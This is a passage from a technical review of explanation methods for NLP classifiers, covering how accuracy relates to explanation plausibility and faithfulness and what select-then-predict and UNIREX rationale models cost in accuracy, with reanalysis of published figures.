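When Yang and colleagues calculated Acceptability, they gave the scorer the gold label for every input, even when the model had chosen a different one. Suppose the premise is "A man holds a fishing rod beside a lake", the hypothesis is "A man is fishing", and the gold label is entailment. A model answers "neutral" and writes, "A man with a rod beside a lake may be packing up to go home." This is a reasonable defence of "neutral", but the scorer rates it as an explanation of entailment. Since it argues against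 entailment, it will probably get a low score.

This departs from the usual meaning of plausibility, which, according to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), does not depend on whether the explanation is correct. A score closer to that meaning would use the model's own label. For example, the rating form in *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, shows raters the model's predicted label and asks whether they would pick similar words to justify it.

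The effect is a milder version of giving every wrong label a score of zero, and it is easy to calculate. Let *A* be a model's label accuracy, *a* its average score on correctly labelled inputs and *b* its average score on wrongly labelled ones. Then

average score = *A* × *a* + (1 − *A*) × *b*

Take two equally skilled explainers, both with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.1, and give them accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8:

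- 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34
- 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

The gap between the two scores equals the difference in accuracy multiplied by (*a* − *b*), here 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A plot of many such models would show a perfect correlation between accuracy and explanation score, even though no model explains better than another.

The evidence for claim (b) has the same weakness. If a wrong label causes a low score, the low-scoring bands will contain many wrong labels, however well the model explains them.

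Marasović and colleagues set BERTScore to zero whenever the label was wrong, which had a large effect on their results. On e-SNLI, a T5 model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 79.1 and GPT-3 averaged 59.8, but T5 labelled 87.4% of inputs correctly and GPT-3 only 65.4%. Dividing each model's score by its accuracy gives its average on correctly labelled inputs, which is 90.5 for T5 and 91.4 for GPT-3. T5's 19-point lead therefore came entirely from its higher label accuracy.

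One reason to include label accuracy in the score is that someone who uses a model to check facts gains little from a fluent defence of a wrong answer. But the combined score is then not evidence that accuracy and explanation quality are correlated, because accuracy is already part of the score.

The gold-label effect cannot explain the gap between the two T5 models, whose F1 scores are nearly equal. It could explain some or all of the upward trend across the full set of models. Finding out how much would require each model's average Acceptability on the inputs it labelled correctly.

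### Human ratings of correctly labelled inputs

Yang and colleagues also ran a human study and avoided this problem by using only correct predictions. They chose 13 models and three datasets, one from each task. For each model, they took the first 15 correctly labelled inputs for each of the eight labels across the datasets, for a total of 1,560 explanations. Each of the 468 people they recruited rated ten explanations, so every explanation had three raters.

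The study cannot settle claim (a), however, because Yang and colleagues deliberately picked models with high and similar F1 scores. With so little variation in accuracy, any correlation with the human ratings would be hard to detect. Twelve of the 13 models have average ratings between 0.589 and 0.679.

The gap between the two T5 models may be smaller than their Acceptability scores suggest. On the three datasets, the model trained on e-SNLI scored 0.519 and the one trained on e-FEVER scored 0.309, but people rated their explanations almost equally, at 0.678 and 0.653. Much of the gap may therefore come from the scorer giving higher scores to the e-SNLI style.

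Yang and colleagues ran the human study mainly to validate the scorer. The scorer's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.484, the highest of the four automatic measures they tried. The next best, Themis, reached 0.387. Squaring 0.484 gives 0.23, so the scorer's ranking shares less than a quarter of its variation with the human one. The correlation also comes only from correctly labelled inputs, so it does not show how people would rate explanations of wrong labels, where the gold label matters most.

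Marasović and colleagues provide a better test of claim (a) because their models differ widely in accuracy. Their human ratings also cover only correct predictions. The tasks were e-SNLI, ECQA (CommonsenseQA questions with newer human explanations), ComVE (choosing the more nonsensical of two sentences) and SBIC (deciding whether a post is offensive). They fine-tuned three sizes of T5 on 48 examples per task, using UnifiedQA, a version with extra training in question answering, for every task except e-SNLI. For GPT-3, they instead put between 28 and 45 examples in the prompt. Each cell gives label accuracy and then human-rated plausibility, both out of 100.

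| Model (parameters) | e-SNLI | ECQA | ComVE | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (200 million) | 79.2 / 16.7 | 41.4 / 25.5 | 67.3 / 13.8 | 67.5 / 58.0 |
| Large (770 million) | 84.8 / 32.7 | 57.2 / 30.3 | 81.3 / 25.6 | 71.1 / 61.8 |
| 3B (2.8 billion) | 87.4 / 41.6 | 65.9 / 34.2 | 89.0 / 33.4 | 71.7 / 64.2 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 65.4 / 42.4 | 60.6 / 45.1 | 74.0 / 42.2 | 74.2 / 72.7 |

Among the three T5 sizes, accuracy and plausibility rise together on all four tasks. This supports claim (a), since wrong labels cannot lower the plausibility score. But GPT-3 is less accurate than the 3B model on three of the four tasks, and people rated its explanations higher on all four. Plausibility therefore rises with parameter count on every task, but accuracy does not. Larger models may write better explanations for reasons that only sometimes improve their labels. Human-written explanations scored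 between 70.9 and 79.8, so every model had room to improve.

The SBIC scores look high because the models learned to explain harmless posts with a stock sentence saying that the post does not imply anything offensive, and raters nearly always accepted it. On offensive posts alone, plausibility ranges from 21.4 for the base model to 52.6 for GPT-3, and the models rank in the same order as before.

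Rating only correct predictions introduces a bias of its own, because a more accurate model is also rated on its explanations of harder inputs. Suppose 60 of 100 inputs are easy and 40 are hard, and every model's explanations score 0.8 on easy inputs and 0.4 on hard ones. A weak model that labels only the easy inputs correctly averages 0.8. A stronger model that also gets 20 hard ones right averages (60 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4) / 80 = 0.7, although its explanations are just as good on inputs of the same difficulty.

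Within the T5 family, this bias works against the larger models, so it probably doesn't explain the rise in their ratings. But it may have helped GPT-3. On e-SNLI, GPT-3's lead over the 3B model is 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. Its leads of 10.9 points on ECQA and 8.8 on ComVE are harder to dismiss.

Wiegreffe and colleagues avoided both biases by giving GPT-3 the gold label to explain, because raters in their pilot studies tended to mark down explanations of labels they disagreed with. GPT-3 wrote competitive explanations of the gold label even for inputs it had labelled wrongly on its own. This counts against claim (b), since it suggests that GPT-3's ability to justify an answer was partly separate from its ability to choose one. The drawback of this method is that the model no longer explains a label it chose itself.

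Extractive rationales provide another counterexample, because accuracy was a poor guide to how closely they matched human ones. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) asked four models to label film reviews as positive or negative and, after a correct label, to pick out the words that supported it. They measured agreement with human highlights by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of English reviews, Mixtral labelled 98% and 100% correctly, but its kappa was only 0.32 to 0.35. Llama 2 labelled 88% and 85% correctly and, like the other two models, had a kappa between 0.53 and 0.60. One of those two, Llama 3, had an accuracy of 98%, so high accuracy and high agreement could occur together.

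### Correlations from a handful of models

*What-if I ask you to explain* (Rajagopal, Tandon and colleagues, 2020) reports the most striking figure in favour of claim (a), a correlation of 0.98 between answer accuracy and explanation accuracy. The paper's system, QUARTET, reads a description of a process, such as how sound reaches the brain, and predicts how a change would affect an outcome, answering "more", "less" or "no effect". Its explanation is a chain of up to two sentences from the description, with a direction of change for each.

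Rajagopal and colleagues assume that both sentences change in the same direction, so a model only has to predict the first sentence, the second sentence, their direction and the effect on the outcome. They define explanation accuracy as the average accuracy of these four predictions and correlate it with answer accuracy. But the effect on the outcome is also the answer to the question, so answer accuracy makes up a quarter of explanation accuracy.

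The table behind the correlation has seven rows at most:

| System | Answer accuracy | First sentence | Second sentence | Direction | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.33 | 12.50 | 12.50 | 33.33 | 22.91 |
| Outcome only | 44.82 | 32.77 | 32.77 | 33.50 | 36.00 |
| Always "no effect" | 41.80 | 41.80 | 41.80 | 41.80 | 41.80 |
| Tagging model | 58.34 | 42.26 | 37.03 | 56.74 | 48.59 |
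| BERT with explanation | 75.06 | 38.66 | 38.66 | 69.20 | 55.40 |
| QUARTET | 82.07 | 69.24 | 65.97 | 75.92 | 73.30 |
| Humans | 96.30 | 75.90 | 66.10 | 88.20 | 81.63 |

The correlation across all seven rows is 0.97, and it falls only to 0.94 when the answer is removed from the explanation score. The overlap between the two scores therefore matters less here than the choice of rows. Any two measures of competence will correlate strongly across a set that ranges from random guessing to human performance. Only three rows are for trained models that see the whole question, and two of those contradict the pattern. BERT answers 16.7 points more accurately than the tagging model, but it picks the first sentence less accurately and the second only slightly more accurately. It also picks both sentences less accurately than the baseline that always answers "no effect" and so never picks any.

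Explanation accuracy is a strict measure of plausibility, because the dataset accepts only one chain per question. Rajagopal and colleagues examined QUARTET's errors and found that 22% of the explanations scored as incorrect were reasonable.

A more recent audit also compares explanations from few models. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) studied language models as judges, which label another model's output (for example, as harmful or not harmful) and explain their verdicts. It tested the accuracy of 30 conversational models but inspected the explanations of three. GPT-4o, the most accurate judge, and QwQ, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, gave high-quality explanations in up to 98% of the cases inspected. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B did so in 80% to 86% of cases, depending on the prompt.

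Biskupski and Kleber conclude that explanation quality correlates with correct judgement. Their result fits claim (a), but three models are too few to establish a correlation, and they had picked Qwen2.5 7B as a baseline they expected to explain worse. Label accuracy may also have influenced the quality ratings. The few explanations from GPT-4o and QwQ that they marked as insufficient reflected a different interpretation of the task from the human annotator's and were not necessarily incorrect. The faults in Qwen2.5 7B's explanations, which were often too general or did not match its own verdict, are better evidence because they do not depend on the gold label.

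### Right and wrong labels from the same model

For claim (b), Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to quote evidence from a document and then label the document. They used 300 inputs from each of five datasets and compared the quotations with evidence marked by humans. The table gives GPT-4's results, first for correct labels and then for wrong ones.

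| Dataset | Wrong labels | Evidence F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 41 | 0.71 / 0.59 | 0.84 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.62 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 50 | 0.76 / 0.11 | 0.84 / 0.12 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks) | 77 | 0.85 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.18 | 0.94 / 0.92 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 20 | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.48 | 0.62 / 0.33 |
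| HealthFC (health claims) | 55 | 0.37 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.36 | 0.38 / 0.29 |

On every dataset, evidence is worse when the label is wrong, as claim (b) predicts, but the gap is very wide only on SciFact and WikiAttack, where recall hardly changes and precision falls sharply. Elbakian and Carton conclude that when GPT-4 mislabelled an example from either dataset, it had mostly found the right evidence, but was misled by extra quotations on SciFact and misinterpreted the evidence on WikiAttack.

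Another possible reason is how the datasets handle missing evidence. In WikiAttack, annotators marked evidence only in comments that contain an attack, and SciFact has a "no info" label for claims that the abstract neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose GPT-4 labels a harmless comment as an attack and quotes a phrase from it. Precision is zero because there is no human evidence to match, but the scoring may count recall as perfect because there is none to miss. Many such cases would produce this pattern of low precision and high recall, and the wrong label would then guarantee a bad evidence score, much as it does with Acceptability. The smaller gaps on MultiRC and Evidence Inference are probably a better estimate of how strongly errors in GPT-4's labels and evidence are related.

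Gemini's evidence on Evidence Inference was worse when its labels were wrong, with precision falling from 0.63 to 0.39 and recall from 0.61 to 0.41. Its F1 scores seem to show almost no gap there, at 0.83 for correct labels and 0.81 for wrong ones, and none on MultiRC and HealthFC. These F1 scores do not fit the rest of its results. An F1 score can never exceed the average of precision and recall, which for correct labels on Evidence Inference was 0.62.

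An experiment with a graduate economics exam separates correctness from plausibility more clearly. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) compares language models' answers to the original questions with their answers to versions containing a red herring. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the red herrings lowered answer accuracy from 0.622 to 0.491. The score for correct reasoning fell almost as much, from 0.579 to 0.459, but the score for coherence, the closest of these measures to plausibility in the strict sense, fell only from 0.859 to 0.846.

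Work on image classification also found that the link between accuracy and explanation quality depends on which aspect of quality researchers measure. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) had a language model score explanations on nine measures. Only one, local discriminativeness, was consistently and strongly associated with classification accuracy, though its rank correlations were only 0.21 to 0.35.

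A coherent explanation of a wrong answer can still persuade people. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a model's explanation convincing even though its prediction was wrong. Explanations can also mislead models used as judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding an explanation to a wrong answer about an image raised the judges' average rating of the answer by 0.08 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Combining the answer and explanation in a single response increased the effect to 0.20 to 0.23.

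This makes claim (b) hard to test. Raters who know the gold label tend to mark down every defence of a wrong answer, which exaggerates the difference between explanations for right and wrong labels. If they don't know the label, a defence may persuade them that a wrong answer is right, which hides the difference.

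## What it costs to predict from only part of the text

An explanation can persuade people even if it played no part in the model's choice of label. Select-then-predict models limit this risk by withholding most of the text from the component that outputs the label. Since the withheld words might have helped that component choose correctly, these models directly test claim (c), that requiring a model to be explainable lowers its accuracy.

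### How a select-then-predict model works

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design in 2016. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, describe a current version, in which two neural networks learn together. Given the review "The plot drags but the acting is superb", the model works as follows:

1. The selector reads the whole text and scores each word for keeping or dropping.
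2. The scores become a mask, a list of ones and zeros. Keeping only "acting" and "superb" gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1.
3. The program multiplies each word's embedding by its mask value, which replaces the other six words with zeros.
4. The predictor receives the masked text and outputs a label.

Nobody tells the selector which words matter. Both networks learn by reducing

loss = −log *p*(gold label | masked text) + λ × (words kept − *L* × target share)²

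where *L* is the length of the text and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. With a target share of 25%, the eight-word review has a target of two words. Keeping two costs nothing and keeping five costs 9λ.

The mask makes training difficult because a small change in the selector's scores usually leaves every one and zero unchanged, so there is no gradient to learn from. Lei and colleagues sampled masks at random and reinforced those that led to good predictions, but this makes learning noisy. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) drew mask values from a distribution that allows exact zeros and ones but still provides gradients. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem by training an ordinary classifier on the full text, taking the words it weighted most heavily as rationales, and then training the selector and the predictor separately. Most later systems add random noise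 to the selector's scores and compute gradients from a smooth approximation of the mask.

Dai and Goebel describe a further "chicken and egg" problem. The selector learns from the predictor's success, but the predictor can learn only from the words the selector passes to it. If the selector starts by choosing poor words and the predictor adapts to them, training rewards the selector for continuing to choose poorly. A select-then-predict model may therefore lose accuracy because training failed to find the right words, even when a few words would have been enough.

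### Measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the two deletion tests from ERASER, depend on how many words count as the rationale. Chan and colleagues therefore average them over several lengths. With *r*ₖ as the highest-scoring *k*% of the words in input *x*,

- comprehensiveness = average over *k* of [ *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*ₖ) ]
- sufficiency = average over *k* of [ *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r*ₖ alone) ]

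Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.96 on a full review, and the tests produce these invented figures:

| Rationale | *p* without it | *p* from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% of words | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Top 20% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Top 50% | 0.30 | 0.95 |

Comprehensiveness is (0.06 + 0.26 + 0.66) / 3 = 0.33, where higher is better. Sufficiency is (0.36 + 0.11 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.16, where lower is better.

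A select-then-predict model automatically gets a perfect sufficiency score of zero because its predictor receives only the rationale. But a model that ignores its input also gets zero. Chan and colleagues tested A2R, a select-then-predict model from 2021, on the reading comprehension questions of MultiRC. Its sufficiency was 0.000, but its macro F1 was 36.39 with no variation between runs, which suggests that it gave every question the same answer.

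Comprehensiveness can mislead in the opposite direction. If a review contains five compliments, deleting the one the predictor used leaves four others, and the probability hardly falls. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) similarly argues that sufficiency reflects how the surrounding words interfere with the rationale more than the rationale's own strength. A model that relies on a shortcut elsewhere in the text can score badly even when the rationale is informative.

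### The information bottleneck

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derived a different sparsity penalty from information theory. Their rationales consist of whole sentences. Write *X* for the text, *Z* for the rationale and *Y* for the label. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *B*) is the amount by which knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. A good rationale should carry a lot of information about the label and little else about the text, so the aim is to minimise

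β × *I*(*X*; *Z*) − *I*(*Z*; *Y*)

where β sets the importance of brevity. Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so Paranjape and colleagues replaced both with bounds:

1. *I*(*Z*; *Y*) depends on the true probability of each label given a rationale. Using the predictor's own probability *q*(*y* | *z*) instead gives a lower bound, which rises as the ordinary prediction loss, −log *q*(*y* | *z*), falls.
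2. *I*(*X*; *Z*) depends on how often each rationale would occur across all texts. Using a fixed guess *r*(*z*), called the prior, gives an upper bound. The bound is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selector's distribution over rationales and the prior. This divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.
3. To make *Z* readable, let it be the text multiplied by a mask *m*. The selector keeps sentence *j* with probability θⱼ, while the prior keeps every sentence with the same probability π. The divergence then splits into one term per sentence, plus a term that they treat as constant and drop.

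The result is

loss = average of [ −log *q*(*y* | *m* · *x*) ] + β × Σⱼ KL(θⱼ ‖ π)

KL(θ ‖ π) = θ log(θ/π) + (1 − θ) log((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

The prior π is the share of sentences that the selector should keep on average. With π at 0.2, the penalty for a sentence is zero if its θ is 0.2, about 1.15 if its θ is 0.9, and about 0.18 if its θ is 0.01. The selector therefore moves θ away from 0.2 only when this improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty. A plain penalty on length, by contrast, is lowest when the selector keeps nothing.

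Paranjape and colleagues set π, the target share of sentences to keep, to 0.20 for the fact-checking dataset FEVER, 0.25 for MultiRC and 0.40 for the film reviews in Movies. Their selectors came close to their targets. On BoolQ, with a target of 20%, their selector kept 22% of sentences, while one penalized only for exceeding the target kept 4%. On FEVER, raising π improved accuracy but reduced agreement with the shorter human rationales.

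The table gives 2020 test scores for BERT-base models as weighted F1, a variant of F1 in which common categories count for more. The models with learned rationales were trained without human rationales, except in the row where a quarter of the training examples included them.

| What the predictor reads | FEVER | MultiRC | Movies | BoolQ | Evidence Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 89.5 | 66.8 | 91.0 | 65.6 | 52.1 |
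| Learned rationale, no sparsity term | 82.8 | 60.1 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 43.0 |
| Learned rationale, information bottleneck | 84.7 | 62.1 | 84.0 | 65.2 | 46.3 |
| Learned rationale, 25% annotated | 88.8 | 66.4 | 85.4 | 63.4 | 46.7 |
| Gold rationale | 91.8 | 76.6 | 97.0 | 85.9 | 71.7 |

With the information bottleneck, predicting from the rationale alone lowered performance by between 0.4 points (BoolQ) and 7.0 points (Movies). This supports claim (c), but two other results in the table complicate it.

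The sparsity term improved the score on all five datasets, by 1.9 to 5.8 points, although it is an extra restriction. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that it helps the model generalise. A simpler possible explanation is the way they tested the models. To compare methods fairly, they gave each one the same budget of sentences at test time, apparently including the model trained without a sparsity term. That model could learn to predict from many sentences and then had to predict from only a few.

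A side experiment supports this explanation. When Paranjape and colleagues let a model with an ordinary length penalty learn its own target, it kept 99% of the sentences in Movies and 98% in FEVER. On development data, it scored 89.9 and 89.0, close to the full-text scores of 88.0 and 90.5. A selector that is free to keep nearly everything does little harm to scores, so the low scores without a sparsity term probably come from cutting the text at test time.

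### Why gold rationales beat the full text

Surprisingly, models trained and tested on only the gold rationales outscored models given the full text on every dataset. The hard part of predicting from only some of the text may therefore be finding the right short passages.

The largest leads may be wrong because the gold scores for BoolQ and Evidence Inference are probably swapped in one table. The test results give 85.9 for BoolQ and 71.7 for Evidence Inference, but the development results give 71.65 and 85.39. If the test table is wrong, the lead on BoolQ shrinks from 20 points to about 6.

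The "full text" was also incomplete on BoolQ and Evidence Inference. BoolQ articles average 3,300 tokens and BERT could read only 512, so Paranjape and colleagues kept the one stretch of text whose words best matched the question. For Evidence Inference, only 51.8% of these stretches contained a gold rationale, so the full-text model often lacked the evidence that the gold model received.

The models with 25% annotation provide better evidence that most of the performance loss comes from the difficulty of finding the right passage. Their rationales had the same sentence limit as the other learned rationales, so they could improve only by choosing or using those sentences better. They recovered 4.1 of the 4.8 points lost on FEVER and 4.3 of the 4.7 lost on MultiRC. But they recovered only 1.4 of the 7.0 lost on Movies, and on BoolQ they did worse than the model with no annotations.

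Annotators may also have revealed the answer through the sentences they chose to mark. For example, a review might contain three sentences of praise and three of complaint, so that a reader of the full text could only guess the author's verdict. An annotator who knows that the verdict is positive would mark the praise. A model that sees only the marked sentences would then output "positive" without having weighed the praise against the complaints.

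Information theory makes the difference precise. If a selector chooses *Z* by reading *X* alone, then

*I*(*Z*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

because selecting words cannot add information about the label. An annotator who knows the label chooses *Z* from both *X* and *Y*, so the inequality no longer applies. A higher score from a shorter text does not prove that this happened, though, since real models never use all the information in a text and may do better with fewer distractions.

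MultiRC separates the two explanations fairly well. DeYoung and colleagues attached each rationale to a question, and the model judges each candidate answer as true or false. The same sentences therefore accompany right and wrong answers, so the choice of sentences cannot reveal which answers are right. Gold rationales still raised the score from 66.8 to 76.6, so a large part of the loss in score on MultiRC seems to come from failing to find the right passage.

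Leakage is more plausible on Movies, where annotators marked the passages that supported the review's label. One review that misled Paranjape and colleagues' model pans *Babe: Pig in the City* after praising the original *Babe*. Someone who knows that the review is negative would leave out the praise, but a selector has to infer the label first. This may be why annotations helped so little on Movies. A cleaner test would have annotators mark the passages before they learn the label.

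### Selectors that encode the label

A learned selector reads the whole text, so it can work out the label even though it does not receive it at test time. It can then signal the label to the predictor through its choice of token. Suppose a selector classifies reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, and keeps only a full stop from those it classifies as positive and only a comma from the rest. The predictor learns this code and also reaches 90% accuracy from a single token, with perfect sufficiency. Most reviews contain both punctuation marks, so the rationale gives a reader no information about why a review is positive.

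*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example, which it describes as cherry-picked. The selector chose only the full stop from a positive review of a beer's appearance that begins "murky, semi-opaque honey", and the predictor correctly output "positive". The full stop faithfully shows what the predictor used, but it doesn't explain how the whole system reached the label, because the selector had already classified the review.

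Liu and colleagues tested whether predictors rely on such codes by training an attacker, a second selector trained to select text from each review that would make the predictor output the wrong label. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard model. They then trained the predictor to favor neither label when given the attacker's selections, and the success rate fell to around 50%. A successful attack is imperfect evidence of a code, because a mixed review also contains genuine evidence for the wrong label.

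Another experiment by Liu and colleagues is less convincing. They trained a predictor on a random 10% of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little sentiment. They conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But its accuracy did not carry over to validation data, and a random selection cannot carry information about the label, so it had probably memorised the training examples.

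Models with similar accuracy can differ in the quality of their rationales. On reviews of hotel service, the standard model had an accuracy of 97.5%, and its rationales had an F1 of 33.5 against human rationales. The model trained against the attacker had an accuracy of 97.0% and a rationale F1 of 47.1.

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from this. Liu and colleagues judge models mainly by their overlap with human rationales. Dai and Goebel object that a model trained on biased data might diagnose cancer from the name of a hospital. Highlighting the name would be faithful and warn doctors about the model, but it would score badly on overlap. They prefer to measure accuracy under a limit on rationale length. That measure handles the hospital case well, but it would also give a perfect score for highlighting only the full stop. Dai and Goebel acknowledge the risk of hidden codes,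 but neither measure can detect both problems.

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, call this problem the dominant selector and review several remedies. One adds a complement predictor, which tries to label the text from the words the selector leaves out, and trains the selector to make it fail. If the selector keeps only a full stop, the complement predictor still sees all the praise and succeeds, so training penalizes the selector. Brinner and Zarrieß consider this only a partial solution.

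### Training for three aims at once

UNIREX, the framework of Chan and colleagues, lets the predictor read the full text and adds the requirements for a good rationale to the training objective:

loss = task loss + α_c × comprehensiveness loss + α_s × sufficiency loss + α_p × plausibility loss

The α weights set the importance of each aim. The task loss is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the plausibility loss measures how far the rationale departs from human highlights. The comprehensiveness loss compares the prediction loss on the full text with the loss after removing the rationale:

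comprehensiveness loss = max(−*m*, loss on full text − loss without rationale) + *m*

Suppose the model gives the gold label a probability of 0.9 on the full text and 0.3 without the rationale. The prediction losses are 0.11 and 1.20, and subtracting the second from the first gives −1.10 when the unrounded values are used. If the margin *m* is 1, the comprehensiveness loss is zero, and a worse prediction without the rationale would not reduce it further. The sufficiency loss works the same way, but penalises the model for doing worse on the rationale alone than on the full text.

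In UNIREX, picking the top *k*% of words blocks gradients, so the faithfulness losses cannot directly train the component that scores the words. They mostly train the predictor to depend on the words picked. UNIREX therefore makes explanations more faithful partly by making the model fit the explanation. In one version, the scorer and the predictor share most of their parameters, so every loss affects both.

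The next table compares this shared version with an ordinary model and with FRESH, the select-then-predict method of Jain and colleagues. Chan and colleagues' variant of FRESH picks words by integrated gradients, which they also used to explain the ordinary model. Task scores are accuracy for SST (film-review sentences) and CoS-E, and macro F1 for the other datasets. The other columns compare the ordinary model with UNIREX. Plausibility is agreement with human highlights across all cut-offs, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve.

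| Dataset | Task score: ordinary / FRESH / UNIREX | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 93.8 / 78.8 / 93.7 | 49.9 / 82.6 | 0.119 / 0.302 | 0.258 / 0.113 |
| Movies | 95.3 / 94.0 / 94.8 | 8.9 / 91.7 | 0.134 / 0.313 | 0.219 / 0.213 |
| CoS-E | 63.6 / 24.8 / 62.1 | 40.1 / 75.1 | 0.216 / 0.390 | 0.378 / 0.424 |
| MultiRC | 69.8 / 64.5 / 69.2 | 18.7 / 71.7 | 0.162 / 0.198 | 0.222 / 0.171 |
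| e-SNLI | 90.8 / 72.9 / 90.6 | 47.8 / 87.6 | 0.308 / 0.353 | 0.414 / 0.356 |

UNIREX lost at most 1.5 points of task performance, while FRESH lost between 1.3 and 39. On CoS-E, where each question has five possible answers, FRESH did little better than guessing. UNIREX's large gains in plausibility are unsurprising, because it was trained on human highlights and the ordinary model was not. Its faithfulness improved less consistently, with sufficiency hardly changing on Movies and getting worse on CoS-E.

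Chan and colleagues also combine the three aims in a single score. For each measure, the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1. They average these scores within each aim and then average the results for the three aims. The shared version has the highest combined score on Movies (0.754) and MultiRC (0.784), although its faithfulness scores on these datasets are only 0.362 and 0.377.

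Averaging plausibility, task performance and faithfulness into one score can hide very low faithfulness. On Movies, a version of UNIREX trained without the faithfulness losses scored 1.000 for plausibility, 0.978 for task performance and 0.024 for faithfulness, for a combined score of 0.667. A version trained for faithfulness but not plausibility scored 0.744 for faithfulness but only 0.601 overall. The combined score therefore ranks the less faithful model higher, although Jacovi and Goldberg regard convincing but unfaithful rationales as the most dangerous kind.

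The scores also depend on which methods are in the comparison. One version of UNIREX had a macro F1 of 66.17 on MultiRC, 3.7 points below the best, and received 0.888 for task performance. Its score was that high because three select-then-predict models had F1s of only 36 to 41. Without those three, the same F1 would receive 0.31.

A rationale can score well on plausibility and still contradict the model's predicted label. When trained on human highlights, A2R matched human rationales on SST slightly better than the shared version of UNIREX did. But it classified "bad beyond belief and ridiculous beyond description" as a positive review, and all five annotators gave its rationale the lowest rating for how well it fitted that prediction. The plausibility score doesn't reflect this mismatch because it is calculated by comparing the model's rationale with the human rationale for the gold label,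 without using the model's predicted label.

Chan and colleagues also tested whether faithfulness depends on task performance. They trained models on SST and applied them to other tasks, such as detecting hate speech, where the models performed badly. They conclude that faithfulness and task performance are not strongly correlated. This holds for integrated gradients on an ordinary model, where comprehensiveness minus sufficiency stayed between −0.149 and −0.109 on all six datasets. However, the UNIREX version with separate components produced less faithful rationales on the three unfamiliar tasks, where the difference was only about 0.05, compared with 0.133 to 0.169 on the three sentiment datasets.

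### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Recent select-then-predict models lose very little accuracy on easy tasks. Dai and Goebel cut IMDB film reviews to 256 tokens and trained BERT models of three sizes to label them using only about 10% of those tokens. The table gives accuracy averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Full text | 10% of tokens | 10% of tokens, with a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 91.4% | 91.2% | n/a |
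| BERT-small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT-mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

The loss is 0.2 points for the largest model, less than the variation between runs, and 1.4 for the smallest. In the last column, the smaller models learned to imitate a BERT-base select-then-predict teacher, both the words it selected and its label probabilities. They then beat their own full-text versions, but those had no teacher, so the result does not prove that reading less is better.

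The 7-point loss on Movies in 2020 is not directly comparable with the IMDB result, because IMDB had 20,000 training reviews and Movies had about 1,600, and because selecting single tokens allows a finer choice than selecting sentences. The loss also grows on harder tasks. When Dai and Goebel applied the method to CIFAR-100 images in 20 categories, keeping 15% of each image reduced accuracy from 94.7% to 83.0% for the largest model and from 90.3% to 64.5% for the smallest.

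Brinner and Zarrieß found a similar contrast in text. On Movies, a standard classifier had an F1 of 96.5, and four select-then-predict models scored between 93.0 and 95.5. The test set has about 200 reviews, so one point is about two reviews. On INAS, where the task is to identify which of ten hypotheses in invasion biology an abstract addresses, the standard classifier scored 77.6 and the same four models scored between 61.8 and 75.3. INAS has only 954 papers, and scores vary noticeably between training runs, but the largest loss, about 16 points, is hard to attribute to chance.

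The paper's own model avoids the loss of accuracy by labelling from the full text while scoring each token's relevance to each possible label. It learns the relevance scores from its own predictions on texts with the marked words kept or removed, but this training does not alter how it classifies. Its F1 was 97.5 on Movies and 77.7 on INAS, about the same as the standard classifier's. It had the highest comprehensiveness of any method tested on both datasets, at 0.851 on Movies and 0.697 on INAS.

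The tradeoff is that it does not guarantee that unmarked words had no influence on the predictor. On INAS, its sufficiency was 0.088, worse than the −0.012 of a post hoc method based on Shapley values, so the marked words alone did not always reproduce its prediction.

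## How explaining changes accuracy on different tasks

A select-then-predict model can lose accuracy because its predictor doesn't receive most of the text. A model that writes free-text explanations can still use the full text, so if its accuracy falls, there must be another cause. Either training on explanations changes what the model learns about labelling, or the explanation changes the input from which the model picks a label. The order in which the system produces the label and the explanation determines which of these can happen.

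### Where the explanation goes

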